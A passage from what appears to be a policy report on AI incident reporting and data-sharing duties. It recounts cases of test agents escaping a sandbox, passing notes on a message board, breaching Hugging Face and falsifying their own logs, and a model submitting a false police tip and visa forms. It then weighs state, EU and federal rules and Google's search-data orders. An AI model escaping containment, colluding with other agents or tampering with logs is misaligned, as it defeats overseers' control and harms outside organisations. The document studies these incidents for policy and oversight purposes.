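The agents were looking for the answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to an outside review by METR and the AI control nonprofit Redwood Research.

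Hugging Face had already told law enforcement about the break-in when it published its notice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in when it found Hugging Face credentials among files they had stored outside the company. Hugging Face recognized two of the credentials as ones it had replaced after the attack.

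### What OpenAI could have shared earlier

OpenAI announced the breach one day after linking it to its own tests, faster than any reporting law would have required. But on 26 May, 56 days before the announcement, it had seen agents break its rules on internet access. By 5 July it also knew that agents had taken over a server. News of either event would have been a useful warning to another developer that ran many agents on a shared server.

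OpenAI promptly reported part of what it found, telling JFrog about the flaw in the server software on 6 July, the day after its responders discovered the takeover. Software companies customarily report a flaw in private to whoever can fix it, but AI developers have no equally settled custom for reporting that agents have started passing notes to one another. No single company can fix that problem for all the others.

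OpenAI also did not fully understand the information it had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board in early July, although another team had seen it in May. Before Three Mile Island, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox similarly saw the danger, but the company never warned its customers. A duty to share would therefore have worked only if OpenAI had also been good at passing warnings internally.

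Other developers acted quickly once they knew. By 30 July, nine days after the announcement, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar breakout around the same time. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, the UK AI Security Institute revealed on 4 August that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project during a cybersecurity test.

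Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff first spoke publicly at Black Hat about how the models carried out the attack. The outside review followed in late August, but it covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. METR and Redwood had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had responded. The review therefore left out some of the questions that would most interest another developer, such as why staff let the test continue after the alarm on 27 June.

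Voluntary publication also depends on a company finding each case and choosing to disclose it. Reuters later connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

### The visa forms and the false police tip

Anthropic's two incidents caused less damage than the Hugging Face breach but took longer to become public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that a model filed one visa application in May and 19 more in August, after failing to load the practice form described earlier. Anthropic itself reported the problem to the government.

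The false tip came from a different test. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out on 18 July when it reached a site where the public can send Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

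Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains how the model's instructions allowed it to send the tip. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit filling in forms.

| | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | One application in May, 19 in August | One tip on 18 July |
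| **When Anthropic noticed** | Before the State Department processed any | Late September |
| **Whom it told first** | The federal government | The police, in early October |
| **When other developers could learn of it** | 9 October | 9 October |

The police said they had treated the tip as spam and had not passed it on to investigators. They still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the tip, then no more than about two weeks to tell the police and publish. A legal deadline usually starts when a company discovers an incident, so even a strict one would have saved little time. A requirement to review the logs of automated tests every week would probably have saved much more.

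The timing of the visa applications also shows that a warning may achieve little. Nineteen of the 20 came in August, after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic had disclosed its own three hacks. By then, every developer had reason to check what its test agents could reach. But Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations only after finding the later incidents. It plans to keep access off until it is sure its monitoring catches such behaviour.

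The earlier lesson may have looked too narrow because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sealed environment during a hacking test, while Anthropic's model was filling in a form. A clearinghouse might have drawn the broader lesson that any test agent that can reach real websites can cause trouble. It would still have needed a way to check that developers had acted on that lesson, as the nuclear industry's visiting reviewers do.

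### The rules that might have applied

Five sets of rules or official demands are relevant to incidents like these. The table's last column applies each to the Hugging Face breach.

| | Event covered | Deadline | Recipient | Sharing with other developers | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms, and some dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The state's emergency office | Only through anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 | Not reportable, according to state officials |
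| **New York's RAISE Act** | Similar to California's | 72 hours | The state | No duty | Not yet in force |
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office | No routine duty | OpenAI notified the authorities |
| **White House demand** | Rogue behaviour by AI models | Immediately | The federal government | Not part of the demand | Happened before the demand, which is not binding |
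| **NIST, NSA and CISA guidance** | Control incidents and near misses | None that binds | The three agencies and affected parties | Recommends sharing with the public | Meets the definition, but the guidance is voluntary and came later |

### Why California's law did not apply

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a state hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold".

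The wording of the law makes this easier to understand. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

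Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the breach fell far short of both. It could still fit the final category, deception, because the outside review found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, apparently to deceive OpenAI.

But SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exclusion is sensible, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and would otherwise have to report it every time they succeeded. It is less clear that the exclusion should cover this case, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, and nobody asked the agents to leave the sandbox or falsify their logs. Even without the exclusion, officials would have had to decide that the agents'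 behaviour showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe.

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the outcome by saying that SB 53 is not meant to require an AI company to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable for an ordinary break-in. The Hugging Face breach was unusual because the attacker was the company's own model, acting against its instructions, which is the kind of event lawmakers most wanted to hear about.

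Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which OpenAI opposed and Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits, so an auditor might have seen the warning signs. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now wants SB 53 to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face breach but probably not the visa forms or the police tip, because the models sent those without breaking through anyone's security.

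Even if SB 53 had applied, other developers might have learned little from OpenAI's report. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Cal OES can share them with the governor, legislators, the federal government and other state agencies, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents. If Cal OES had received a report in August 2026, other developers would have learned of the incident from that summary months after OpenAI's own announcement.

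According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers also send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal a danger before it causes an incident, but only if the developer has assessed that danger.

It is also hard to tell whether companies obey SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Unlike a clinical-trial registry, Cal OES has no list of events to check the reports it receives against.

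Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law is due to take effect in January 2027, so it did not apply to the breach. Its shorter deadline would not have helped if New York had interpreted its threshold as California did.

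### Why telling the EU was not the same as telling other developers

OpenAI informed EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code of Practice sets out how its signatories, including OpenAI, should report them.

Under the Code, a developer must make its first report within two to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is. For a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days from learning that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July. After the first report, the developer must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned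 with AI risks, the reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the repairs and the root cause.

Another developer would want to read almost exactly that, but the reports go only to the authorities. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. It does not require them to turn the reports into lessons for the industry, or the developer to send those lessons to anyone else.

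The EU rules do not require an independent investigation either. The AI Office can ask questions, but the developer does the root-cause analysis and may miss or play down its own organisational failures. Babcock & Wilcox, for example, would probably not have given a full account of why nobody acted on its engineers' warnings.

The Act also mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never for sale, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which gave OpenAI a stronger reason to report. It would be less clear whether a company had to report a breach that involved only an unreleased model, which is partly why GovAI wants reporting laws to cover training, testing and internal use explicitly.

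### Whether the White House demand is binding

The visa applications prompted the federal government to act. In October, President Trump's newly created task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate late notice or inadequate repairs.

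No statute or regulation backs the demand, despite its stern wording, so a developer would not break the law merely by ignoring it. In September, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general federal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. The task force did not create one, and according to the White House, it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October.

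Some existing laws cover parts of the problem:

- Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A near miss could be very important to other developers without affecting the share price.
- All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had not affected its customers' data.
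- The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers, for example by concealing a known security weakness while advertising its product as safe.

The FTC's powers give the demand some force, because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's four leaders. A company might report an incident to avoid his attention, but that is a weak basis for a reporting system because companies cannot tell in advance which omissions will get them into trouble.

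The day after the task force met, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance, which contains the definition of a control incident given earlier in this report. Hoefer points out that an event can meet the definition even if it affects nobody outside the company. By that standard, OpenAI had a control incident no later than 26 June, when agents took over its server. The Hugging Face breach was either a second incident or a more serious stage of the first.

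The visa applications also seem to qualify, since the model left its practice environment for a live government system. The police tip is a harder case because the definition requires uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on web pages and had not forbidden it to submit forms, so a company could argue that its model stayed within its instructions, even if those instructions were badly written. A reporting law based on this definition should therefore also cover harm to outsiders, whether or not the model crossed a limit.

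Under the guidance, companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did and look for the root cause. These steps would help other developers if they saw the results. They would also have helped OpenAI, whose agents had tampered with their own logs.

The administration has since become more accommodating. In mid-November the task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months if they voluntarily report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. The task force worried that fear of punishment would discourage sharing.

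This is a limited safe harbour. Each agency must decide whether to follow the advice, which does not bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits. The task force is also working with developers on a standard way to report. It gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle the government's approach, so companies may have a clearer process by then.

### How much sooner a report could have arrived

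A reporting law can fail because its definition is too narrow or because its deadline is too long. The next table shows the reporting deadline OpenAI would have had for each of four events if a law had covered it, counting from the day OpenAI learned of the event.

| What OpenAI learned | Due under a 15-day deadline | Due under a 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents had reached the internet | 10 June | 29 May |
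| 27 June: agents were probing its research network | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July: agents had taken over a server | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July: its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

The break-in began on 11 July. With a 15-day deadline, only a law that covered the events of 26 May would have produced a report before then. With a 72-hour deadline, a law that covered any of the first three events would have produced one in time. A law that covered only the final event would have added nothing under either deadline, because OpenAI announced that event on 21 July anyway.

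The definition therefore mattered more than the deadline. Merken and Scarcella mention proposed federal legislation that would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Such a rule could have covered the events in May, long before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed.

Even an early report might not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated the takeover of 5 July and closed the gaps it found, but its agents found a new way out three days later. An official who received a report on 8 July would have had three days to understand a problem that OpenAI's own experts had underestimated, and would have needed the power to stop the tests. Other developers could have gained more, because a short warning at the end of May would have given them almost eight extra weeks to check their own systems.

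### What the Joint Commitment and the FRONTIER Act would add

The administration has so far preferred agreements to regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the administration released its September accord with AI companies alongside an executive order, the vice president praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

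Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, discusses what appears to be the same agreement under its formal name, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono welcomes it as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves some questions open. The terms Mascellino describes, including outside audits, concern how each company runs itself. An auditor might discover an incident the company had missed, but agreeing to an audit does not oblige anyone to send the findings to competitors, and a company that broke its promise would face no legal penalty.

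The FRONTIER Act would create legal duties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It grew out of a discussion draft that they had released in June, which Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes. Under the draft, large frontier developers would:

- publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and a safety report before each new frontier model goes into use;
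- report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body in the Commerce Department;
- accept audits by independent organisations that the center had licensed, and report any potential hazard that an auditor found.

Both companies' incidents showed that a developer can report only what it notices. The audits would address this weakness, since an outsider reading OpenAI's logs in June might have recognized the message board as a danger. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, the same as in SB 53, looks weak. The draft covered developers with revenues above $500 million, so one fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue (1 ÷ 500). As with late clinical-trial results, companies may worry more about publicity or losing an official's goodwill than about the fine.

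J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that the draft would achieve little unless the government hired people to enforce it. The history of the FDA's reporting law supports that concern.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the bill would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and the similar law in Illinois. One national system would be simpler for developers and could send every report to the same office, where analysts could look for patterns. But any gap in the federal definition of an incident would apply nationwide, because states could no longer fill it with broader rules of their own.

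Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which leaked in October. Hashim prefers its provisions on security and on models that escape containment but considers it much weaker overall. Under this draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves, so a developer could choose the least demanding one. The draft would also override state laws, though an Anthropic official said the company would revise that language. By early December, there was no sign that Congress had passed either proposal. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have sent accident reports to the federal center, not to other developers.

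### The objection about trade secrets

NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the June draft's audits and data-sharing requirements "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". Its objection was to sharing information with auditors and the government. Developers would have a stronger case against sharing the same information with competitors, who could use it in their next product.

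OpenAI's technical report suggests that the risk of disclosure is real but manageable. The report describes in detail how the company's agents communicated, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, but it leaves out OpenAI's training data and refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1". JFrog had already received the details of the software flaws so that it could prepare fixes. If OpenAI could publish this much, a law could reasonably require it to share at least as much with other developers.

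But the report also disclosed information about OpenAI's plans. It said that the main model had learned to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents, and that another test model belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next release. OpenAI could have left out the remark about Astra without making the lesson less useful.

Information about training for persistence is harder to remove from incident reports. OpenAI concluded that persistence is valuable but can make a model's misbehaviour worse. Persistence also helps to explain why agents kept looking for a way out when their tasks seemed impossible. A competitor training its own agents to persist would need to know this, but a company could plausibly call such details about its training a trade secret. If an authority removed everything about training from incident reports, it would sometimes remove the explanation of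 what caused the incident.

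## Special duties for dominant firms

The European Union and a US court have both ordered Google to give search data to its rivals, who have no such duty themselves. It is too early to judge the results, because European sharing begins in January 2027 and American officials spent most of 2026 setting up their scheme. Both orders are meant to increase competition, so AI lawmakers can learn more from the rules on who receives the data than from the choice of which data to share. California and the EU already impose extra safety duties on some AI developers based on revenue or computing power, but these tests miss some developers that could cause serious harm. Leading developers should probably have to share more test results than small ones. The case for exempting small developers from incident reporting is much weaker, since their accidents can be just as instructive and a short report takes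 little work.

### Europe's order on search data

An asymmetric duty binds only firms above a threshold of size, market power or model capability. For example, Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act applies to search engines run by "gatekeepers", the largest digital platforms. Google is the only gatekeeper the EU has designated for search, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026). Google must offer other search engines anonymised data, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, about what people search for, which results they see and what they click.

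Google has had more than 90% of the European search market for decades, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Every search helps it learn which results people find useful, so its results improve and attract more searches. A small search engine gets too few searches to catch up. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) argues that sharing search data should lower this barrier.

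The duty took effect in March 2024, but Google's initial offer left out 90–100% of unique search queries and excluded AI chatbots, and there was no meaningful uptake. Rare queries are probably the most valuable part of the data, because even a small search engine already gets plenty of common ones, such as "weather". After two years of talks, the European Commission opened formal proceedings in January 2026 and issued detailed instructions on 16 July. The instructions are binding, but this type of proceeding cannot lead to a fine, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

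Google must now share the same kinds of data it uses to improve its own search engine, though not its algorithms. To qualify, a recipient must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have run a search engine there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Chatbots that search the web can qualify. Google can refuse companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data-protection risk.

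To anonymise the data, Google has to remove usernames, IP addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily link one person's searches. It also has to delete queries that contain rare terms, such as full names or bank account numbers. It then has to remove or generalise details until every user shares a location, device type and language with at least 999 others. The chance of identifying a user from those three facts is then at most 0.001, far below the European Medicines Agency's limit of 0.09 for trial reports.

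The wording of a search can still reveal someone's identity, so the Commission also relies on contracts. Recipients must keep the data separate from other datasets, must not try to identify anyone, and may use it only to improve their search services. An independent auditor checks them before they receive any data, again within six months, and then every year.

The price covers Google's added cost of sharing, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. Recipients split common one-off costs. For data that cost €12 million to prepare, each company would owe €3 million if four signed up at the start, but €6 million if only two did. A scheme that attracts few recipients can therefore become too expensive for small companies.

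Google sued in late September and asked the court to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, argued that the order would expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation, and would endanger trade secrets and national security (AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026)). There was no sign of a ruling on the suspension by early December.

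DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, has the opposite complaint. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, reports that DuckDuckGo asked who would check the figures Google supplies about its costs and privacy filters. This is a good question because those figures affect what rivals pay and how much data they get. PPC Land reports that, according to the Commission's published decision, Google's own privacy method had thrown away almost every rare search.

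### The American remedy

The European duty applies to Google because of its size, whether or not it has done anything wrong, while the American one is a remedy for breaking the law. In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, and in December 2025 the court ordered it to share data with "qualified competitors". Public Knowledge (2026), a consumer group that supports the remedy, argues that monopolists are subject to different rules from their competitors. No court has found that a developer unlawfully maintained a monopoly in AI models, so a special duty for leading AI developers would have to come from a legislature, as the European one did.

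The table compares the two orders. The American terms come from the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025).

| | EU order | US judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Searches, the results shown, their order and users' clicks | A list of the web pages in Google's index, and the user data behind two of its search models |
| **Recipients** | Search engines and chatbots that meet the tests of size, experience and security | Competitors with good data security and a plan to compete in search or search advertising, if they pose no risk to US national security |
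| **Price** | Added cost plus a limited return on capital | Marginal cost |
| **Privacy** | Set rules for deleting and grouping data, plus contracts and audits | Safeguards chosen by the government plaintiffs with a technical committee, plus audits |
| **Permitted use** | Improving search, but not training general-purpose AI models | Search, search advertising and generative AI products |
| **Duration** | Up to five years for each recipient | Six years |

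The US judgment also requires Google to supply finished search results that a competitor can show to its own users. The competitor can use these for no more than 40% of its American queries in the first year, and the limit then falls over five years. The court wanted competitors to build their own search technology instead of depending on Google's.

Setting up the scheme has been slow. The first three members of the technical committee could not begin work until 30 March 2026, after months of negotiation over their contracts. In May, the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) predicted that competitors would get access in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. That August, the department and Google jointly reported that they were still working out where the committee's staff could take jobs afterwards.

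Applying can harm a competitor if it exposes the competitor's plans to the dominant firm. An applicant must explain how it plans to compete, and Google wanted its outside lawyers to see those plans, according to the US Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026). Google argued that it could not properly object to the committee's recommendations without seeing the evidence behind them. Colorado and its allied states replied that nobody associated with Google needed to know how an applicant planned to compete with it.

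Google has also appealed, arguing that the duties are unlawful and could harm advertisers by making fraud harder to detect (MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*). In May the judge refused to pause the duties because sharing was still months away, but left Google free to ask again (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

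### Why safety sharing needs different rules

The search orders will succeed if other search engines improve and win users from Google, whereas a duty to share AI safety findings would succeed if it prevented accidents, even if the leading developer's market share grew. This difference in goals affects almost every detail of the rules.

A search engine needs a huge number of records to improve its rankings, but a developer may need only one page to learn that its test agents can reach the internet. The European order requires Google to wait at least seven days before sharing a search, partly to encourage rivals to develop their own technology. A similar delay would make a safety warning less useful. The EU also forbids recipients to systematically copy Google's results, whereas a safety regulator would want every developer to copy a good safeguard.

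Charging for search data makes sense because the recipient expects to make money from it. But a developer that declined to pay for a safety warning could endanger people who had no say in the decision, so governments or the leading developers should pay for urgent warnings.

Only Google has search data on such a scale, so Google has to share it with everyone else, whereas any AI developer, even one with few customers, can also discover a new failure.

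### Duties that grow with market share

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, an Oxford professor, and Thomas Ramge, a journalist, proposed a more gradual duty, which they call a progressive data-sharing mandate, in their book *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data* (2018). A company whose market share passed a threshold would have to share a random part of its data with competitors that asked, and the part would grow with its market share.

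Suppose each company had to share a percentage of its data equal to half its market share. In a market with 1 billion searches a day, a company with 90% would handle 900 million and share 45% of them, or 405 million. A competitor with 3% would handle 30 million itself, so it could learn from 435 million in total. The leader would have about twice as much data as this competitor, instead of 30 times as much.

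The gradual scale has an advantage over a single threshold because a company that grows slightly does not suddenly face a large new burden. It also leaves the leader with more data than anyone else, so the leader still has a reason to improve its product.

The proposal works for search because one random sample of searches is about as useful as another, but some incidents matter much more than others. If a developer shared a random five of its ten incidents, the most important one would have a 50% chance of staying secret. A developer with a 2% market share might also have the most alarming incident of the year. A gradual scale would better suit the more expensive duties, such as how many tests a developer must run and how fully it must document them.

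### Three ways to choose which AI developers to bind

A law could single out AI developers by market power, by revenue or by the computing power they use in training.

**Market power** takes the longest to establish. Competitors will have waited more than six years for any data since the US government sued Google in October 2020. The EU avoids much of this delay by using fixed thresholds to identify gatekeepers, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. Even so, the first sharing under the new instructions will come almost three years after Google's duty began. AI developers could replace their leading models several times in that period.

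Market power is also a poor guide to danger. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach had no customers. And a company that dominates one market can have competitors that are very large in another. For example, OpenAI, a large AI developer, could benefit from Google's search data.

Revenue is easy to measure and shows roughly what a company can afford. California's SB 53 imposes some duties only on "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A new laboratory with billions from investors but no product would fall below this threshold, and so might a developer that gives its models away.

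**Computing power** is more closely related to what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. SB 53 covers developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. It presumes that general-purpose models above this threshold pose "systemic risk", and their developers must report serious incidents. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it is just as capable, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not as capable as the threshold implies.

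A common estimate multiplies the number of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵

The model would come under the EU's presumption but not under SB 53, however rich its developer was.

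The next table applies the thresholds to five imaginary developers.

| Developer | SB 53: incident reports | SB 53: extra duties for large developers | EU AI Act: systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company with $20 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ calculations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A laboratory with no revenue and an unreleased model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No | Probably not until it puts the model on the EU market |
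| A company with $10 billion in revenue and a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Yes |
| A startup that distilled a stronger model, using 5 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Only if the Commission adds the model |
| A testing firm that runs other companies' models | No | No | No |

SB 53 requires the second developer to report critical safety incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers, so it could ignore the duty without being fined. The testing firm is the most worrying omission, because Trajectory Labs was a testing firm when its agents attacked Epoch AI's website.

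Computing power also becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities over time. Suppose better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that first required 10²⁶ calculations would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, and would fall below even the EU's threshold soon afterwards. Distillation can make the drop much faster. Lawmakers could lower the thresholds, but the rules would then cover many models whose abilities were no longer new.

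No test works well alone. A reasonable law might use computing power to decide who must report incidents, and revenue to decide who must do the more expensive work, roughly as California does. It would also need a way to add a developer or testing firm whose systems turned out to be dangerous, as the EU can do for models.

### Should only the leaders have to share?

Three good arguments support requiring only the leading developers to share data. These developers usually encounter new dangers first because their models are the most capable. They can also bear the cost, which is largely fixed. If preparing reports cost $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while one with $10 million would spend 20%. Finally, small developers would gain the most from the shared lessons because they have few testers of their own.

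The record of clinical trials supports the point about the burden on small firms. Small sponsors complied with the duty to report results far less often than large ones, so a duty on small developers might produce few reports anyway. But reporting trial results takes much more work than writing a short account of an accident. A one-page notice would take a startup a few hours, or perhaps a few days if it hired a lawyer.

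Other developers catch up quickly, which weakens the argument that leaders meet dangers first. If the gap is four to six months, as Meserole told Congress, a dangerous ability that appears in a leading model may be available that soon afterwards in an open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

This short gap makes a leader's warning more urgent. Suppose a developer reports a new danger after 15 days and an authority then takes 120 days to review the report, as European and Canadian drug regulators do. If other developers are 150 days behind, they have only 15 days left to prepare. The gap also makes it risky to exempt the followers, because they may be the first to see what happens when thousands of people use such a model without safeguards.

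Small organisations can also cause new kinds of trouble without using the most capable models. If a startup's agents had accidentally produced a worm like the one University of Toronto researchers demonstrated, a rule that covered only leading firms would not have required it to tell anyone.

Mandatory sharing could also weaken incentives to test. Small developers may rely on the leaders' results, much as drug companies seem to have waited for one another's, and a leader gets less advantage from an expensive test if competitors receive the results for free. The Commission thinks Google will keep its incentive to innovate because it is sharing only part of its data and none of its technology. An AI law could similarly require developers to share their findings but not their testing software. Any duty to test would also have to cover developers that mainly receive results, since their models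 could have different flaws.

Requiring only the leading developers to report can also mislead the public if the reports are published. After GSK's 2004 settlement, outsiders could examine its trials more easily than those of companies that had no duty to disclose theirs. If only the largest AI developers had to publish their incidents, a customer comparing products might conclude, without evidence, that the small developers were safer.

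### Who gives and who receives

The Google orders treat the duty to share data separately from the right to receive it. Google must share its data even if it gets nothing in return, and its competitors must prove that they can be trusted with the data. AI lawmakers should also decide these two questions separately, because the company with the most information to share is not always the one that most needs information from others.

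Security conditions are necessary for the most dangerous material. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a working jailbreak in a given year, independently of the others. With five recipients, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

It rises to 64% with 50 recipients. A law could reasonably allow working attacks to be shared only with a few companies that pass an audit, while everyone else would receive a description of the weakness that would not help an attacker.

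An audit checks directly whether a company can protect information, while the EU's tests of age, users and capital indicate this only roughly. A three-year-old company that entered the European search market last year fails the EU's tests however good its security is, because it is too old to count as a new entrant and has less than two years' experience. An AI law with similar conditions could prevent a startup with a powerful model and excellent security from receiving safety warnings.

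A US law would almost certainly exclude Chinese developers from data sharing on national-security grounds, even though a flaw in a popular Chinese open-weight model could harm people everywhere. Withholding detailed attack methods from them is sensible, but withholding simple lessons, such as the need to disconnect test machines from the internet, would protect very little and could leave a known danger in place.

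A reciprocity rule would let a company receive information only if it also shared its own. This would discourage the free riding in the earlier example. But requiring a certain number of reports would penalize companies that had few incidents and encourage other companies to send trivial reports. A better rule would require each recipient to report every incident that qualifies and to let auditors check its logs.

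Even then, reciprocity should not apply to urgent warnings. If a developer stops receiving them because it concealed an incident, the people who use its model are still exposed to the next flaw. A fine would punish the developer without adding to its users' risk.

Auditors should check the company that shares data as well as those that receive it, for the reason DuckDuckGo raised. The need is greater in AI because recipients cannot tell whether a developer has left out its worst incident. Whoever vets recipients should also be independent of the leading developers. Otherwise a startup might have to show a competitor its security arrangements or plans in order to learn about a dangerous flaw.

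### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

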